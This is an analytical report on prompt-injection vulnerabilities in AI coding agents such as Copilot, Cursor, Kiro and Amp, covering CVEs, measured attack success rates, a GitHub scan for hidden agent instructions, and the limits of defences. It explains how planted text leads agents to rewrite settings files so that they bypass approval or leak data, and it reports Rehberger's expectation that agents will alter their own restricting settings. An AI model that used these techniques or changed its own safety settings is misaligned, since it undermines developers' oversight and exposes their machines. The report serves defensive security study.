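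Ari Marzuk, one of the three people Microsoft credited for the August flaw, wrote on X a week later that he had bypassed CVE-2025-53773 and that the update for CVE-2025-64660 was the fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), which collects data and social media posts about the flaw, reproduces his message. Microsoft first titled the flaw "security feature bypass" and scored it 5.7, or medium, counting only harm to integrity, meaning unauthorised changes. On 25 November it changed the title to "remote code execution", according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), and the score rose to 8.0. Both titles fit, because an attacker would run code by getting past the confirmation prompt. But a company that sorted its updates by severity before the change might have left this one until later. The record named VS Code, which the August record had not done.

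### The IDEsaster study

Marzuk's post also announced a larger study, which he published in December under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs.) The Hacker News reported that he had found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers. Every AI code editor he tested was vulnerable, and the affected products included Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

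In Johann Rehberger's Copilot attack, the agent changed its own settings, which let it run commands without the user's approval. IDEsaster concentrated on attacks that trigger old features of the editor. The agent writes to a file, and the editor reads the file and starts a program named in it. The agent never requests a terminal command, so the approval prompt for terminal commands doesn't appear.

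The Hacker News also puts CVE-2025-53773 in this group. Marzuk's version used the same workspace settings file as Rehberger's but a different kind of setting, which tells the editor where to find a program. Marzuk's version would still have worked if Microsoft had only stopped projects from turning on global auto-approve, but asking the user before any edit to the file interrupts both versions.

Another group of attacks leaked data. The agent read a sensitive file, then wrote a second file that caused the editor to send what the agent had read to the attacker's website. Copilot was among the affected products, but this flaw received no CVE number.

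Marzuk argued that the makers of these tools left the underlying editor out of their threat models. They "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years", he told The Hacker News. A setting that starts a program was a manageable risk when a person had to change it or trust a malicious project that already contained it. Once an agent can change the setting, text written by a stranger may be enough to start the program.

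The total of 30 counts the same technique once for each product it affects, so there were far fewer than 30 separate techniques. The CVE count understates the number of flaws, because some vendors fixed flaws without requesting a CVE number, and Anthropic responded to the Claude Code findings with a security warning. The finding that every tested product was vulnerable is more informative than either number, since these companies had built their agents separately and made similar mistakes.

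### Amp, Kiro and Cursor

Amazon's code editor, Kiro, kept its list of pre-approved terminal commands in the workspace settings file, where the agent could change it freely. Rehberger tested Kiro on its release day, 15 July 2025. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, he recommended moving such options out of the project and into the user's profile.

Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, already kept its list there. Rehberger thought this was usually a good approach, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But he explained in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* that Amp could write outside that folder without approval, so the file's location gave no protection.

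Cursor required approval before its agent edited an existing configuration dotfile but, according to GCVE (2025), not before the agent created a new one. In a project with no MCP settings file, planted text could therefore lead the agent to create one and run the attacker's code. SecurityWeek credited the security company Aim Labs with the discovery and reported a severity score of 8.6.

Sourcegraph fixed Amp within days of Rehberger's report, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, fixed Kiro in three weeks. AWS issued no CVE for the Kiro flaw, but it acknowledged his findings in an October 2025 bulletin on Amazon Q Developer and Kiro (AWS 2025).

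The fixes did not end the problem. Agents in Kiro or Cursor could again get past a confirmation check or a sandbox by writing to files that other software acted on, according to Fishbein's *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (2026), AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) and Debian's *CVE-2026-48124*.

Fishbein and a colleague reported their Kiro flaw on 11 February 2026, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had released a fix. By 20 July, AWS had decided not to issue a CVE for the flaw. However, AWS's June bulletin gives a CVE number to a very similar flaw that was fixed in version 0.11, and Fishbein confirmed the fix for the reported flaw in the same version series. Neither account mentions the other, so a Kiro user can't easily tell whether there was one flaw or two.

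### How often planted commands succeed

The best measurements for Copilot come from AIShellJack, an experiment in which Liu and colleagues planted commands in coding rule files with automatic approval already on. On one TypeScript project, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, the attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time in Copilot and 69.1% in Cursor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 41.1% in Copilot and either 73.9% or 76.8% in Cursor (the paper gives both figures). Cursor with automatic model selection was the most vulnerable configuration, at 83.4%.

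Copilot was more resistant than Cursor with the same models, but it still followed the planted command about half the time. The researchers used VS Code 1.102, which predates the August and September fixes.

A command could count as a success even if it matched only part of what the attacker wanted. However, when two researchers checked a random sample by hand, they found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action.

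The wording of the injected instructions mattered a great deal. In a smaller test on Cursor, the standard version worked in 15 of 20 cases, while one shortened version never worked. Changing what the developer asked for had little effect, so developers gain little protection from phrasing their requests carefully.

### Planted text in real repositories

These experiments measured what happens after an agent reads a malicious instruction. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo estimated how often such instructions appear on GitHub. They scanned about 143 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), mostly from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but sends to agents, narrowed the results with language models, and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

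They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI agents, about 16 per million items. Very few were attacks:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Who usually wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | The project's owners, members and lead developers |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its code reviews | 374 | Contributors and project members |
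| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | Contributors and project members, often through a project's template |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Mostly people with no connection to the project |

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for some other task, and eight were attempts to make it give a false verdict, such as passing an issue it should have stopped. Eleven came from one account, which had planted requests in its own repositories asking visiting agents to promote its work. The attackers often chose prominent targets, with 19 attacks in projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of the 43 may have been tests.

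Nakibly and Babo also checked the README files of two million popular repositories and found attacks in four. There were only two distinct attack texts, each found in two copies of the same project. One was an instruction for coding agents to download and run a large training job without asking the user to confirm.

When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, four models never carried out the planted instruction. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model, did so in eight cases. These rates are much lower than those in AIShellJack, and better models may be part of the reason. But the two experiments used different instructions in different places, and the replay judged only each model's first response. The small model's result is still worrying because projects are likely to choose a cheap model for an agent that reads every new issue.

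The scan also excluded visible text and source code, so it would have missed Rehberger's original demonstration, which put its instructions in a source code file. One attack in 3.3 million items is therefore a minimum for GitHub, and the figure does not apply to web pages.

The public records for CVE-2025-53773 contain no confirmed case of a real attacker using it. CISA recorded no exploitation in August 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) collects social media posts about the flaw up to June 2026, which are about demonstrations and patches and don't identify a victim. (Several list the severity score as 9.6, but Microsoft's score is 7.8.) This is only modest reassurance, because a victim would see their own agent edit a settings file and run a command, and might never connect that with a later theft.

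### Five defences and their gaps

Microsoft's main fix was to require approval for edits to configuration files. Approval fatigue, the usual objection to such requirements, is less of a problem here than for edits in general because agents seldom need to change configuration files. Deciding which files should require approval is a bigger problem, as the November flaw showed.

Even a complete list of configuration files would leave ordinary code unprotected. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told agents to put the attacker's commands into a program's source code, and the agents did so in 277 of 314 cases. Those commands could then run the next time the developer started the program, even with automatic approval off. Microsoft now acknowledges in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that requiring approval for sensitive edits does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands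 and other tools.

Workspace Trust offers broader protection, but developers have to trust a project before Copilot will help them with it. Marzuk's advice to use AI editors only with trusted projects has the same drawback. Microsoft recommends checking a project for tasks, MCP servers and other configuration that can run code before trusting it. This is sensible, but hardest for people new to the project. Trusting a project is also riskier than it was in August 2025, because the MCP servers it defines can now start without a separate prompt.

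A stricter approach is to keep safety settings where the agent cannot write. The Amp case shows that the editor or operating system must enforce this restriction, because moving the settings to a different folder is not enough. VS Code has partly adopted this approach. In the newer kind of Copilot session, it takes saved approvals for terminal commands from the user's settings, not the project's. Companies can also disable permission levels centrally. These measures don't help when the danger comes from a file that controls an ordinary editor feature unrelated to approval, which was Marzuk's main point.

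Sandboxes limit the damage without relying on the model or on the user's attention. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, whatever the planted text led the agent to try. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a sandbox needs both kinds of restriction. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to regain network access.

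The main weakness of sandboxes is that developers want to keep the agent's work. If a command in the sandbox writes a file in the project, a program outside may later read that file and act on it with the developer's full permissions. The sandbox can block known dangerous files, but someone again has to compile a complete list.

The newest of these defences is an automatic reviewer, a second language model that examines each tool call and refers doubtful ones to the user. It doesn't get tired, and it can detect that a command is unrelated to the task. But it can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence it too. In the GitHub replay, the small model followed four of the eight attacks designed to forge a verdict. Those attacks targeted agents that sort issues, so the rate may not apply to permission reviewers. Nakibly and Babo advise that a model's verdict should never open a security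 gate by itself, and that applies to both.

### VS Code's approval levels in late 2026

By late 2026, running without confirmation prompts was no longer an obscure experimental setting in VS Code. Users could choose it from a menu in the chat panel or type a command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes these options for Copilot:

| Option | What runs without asking the user |
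|---|---|
| Manual permissions (the default) | Common read-only commands, and anything the user's rules or saved approvals allow |
| Assisted permissions | Tool calls that a reviewing model approves |
| Allow all | Every tool call in the session |
| Autopilot | Every tool call, while the agent retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise stop it |
| The /yolo command | Every tool call in the current session, until the user turns it off |
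| Global auto-approve | Every tool call in every project |

VS Code shows a warning the first time a user selects Assisted permissions, Allow all, Autopilot or global auto-approve. Microsoft's approvals guide lists automatic approval as a feature of Autopilot, while its security guide describes Autopilot as controlling whether work continues, separately from the permission level. It is safer to assume that Autopilot approves actions automatically.

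Some defaults are more permissive than their names suggest. The Manual permissions setting doesn't prompt the user to approve every action, and Copilot can approve read-only or sandboxed commands even when the user has a rule against them. Sessions that use a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, always run with Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's but doesn't limit the agent's access to the rest of the machine.

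Microsoft has also reduced one protection against untrusted text. The older type of agent session, which it will remove in February 2027, shows the user separate approval requests for contacting a web address and for letting the model read the response. Its replacement shows only the first. The second request gives the user a chance to spot planted text, though hidden text would be easy to miss.

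Terminal sandboxing is independent of these levels, so it still applies under Allow all and Autopilot. At the end of 2026 it was in preview on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, and experimental on Windows itself. It covers terminal commands but not every tool, and it allows outgoing network connections by default. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that sandboxing does not guarantee that data stays on the machine. Unless the user restricts network access, a hijacked agent might still be able to send the project's code to an attacker, even if it cannot damage files elsewhere on the computer.

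### How much autonomy to allow

The best argument for more autonomy is approval fatigue. It may be better to let an agent act freely within firm limits and require approval only for actions that would cross them. Anthropic makes this argument for Claude Code's sandbox. The company behind the Zed code editor turned sandboxing on for all users in version 1.14. It argued that approving each action is tedious and loses some of the benefit of automation, while an agent in YOLO mode could "wreak havoc" on a computer.

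An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also work overnight, or alongside several others, and its models are getting harder to fool.

However, an attacker needs only one success. Fishbein's attack on Kiro worked within one or two attempts in early 2026, when models were considerably better than those tested in AIShellJack. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing a service it is permitted to use. If the agent has credentials for a company's servers, planted text could lead it to deploy bad code there, and Undo would not reverse the deployment.

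Rehberger also expects that, even without an attacker, agents will read their own documentation, find the settings that restrict them and change those settings to finish a task. An agent that can write to its own safety settings would then be dangerous however well it resists prompt injection.

Letting an agent act without approval is easiest to justify in a disposable environment with restricted network access and no valuable credentials. It is much harder to justify on a developer's everyday computer, where the agent may be able to reach private code, saved passwords and company systems. Unless an employer has disabled the option, VS Code offers Allow all in both places, and the developer has to judge where it is appropriate.
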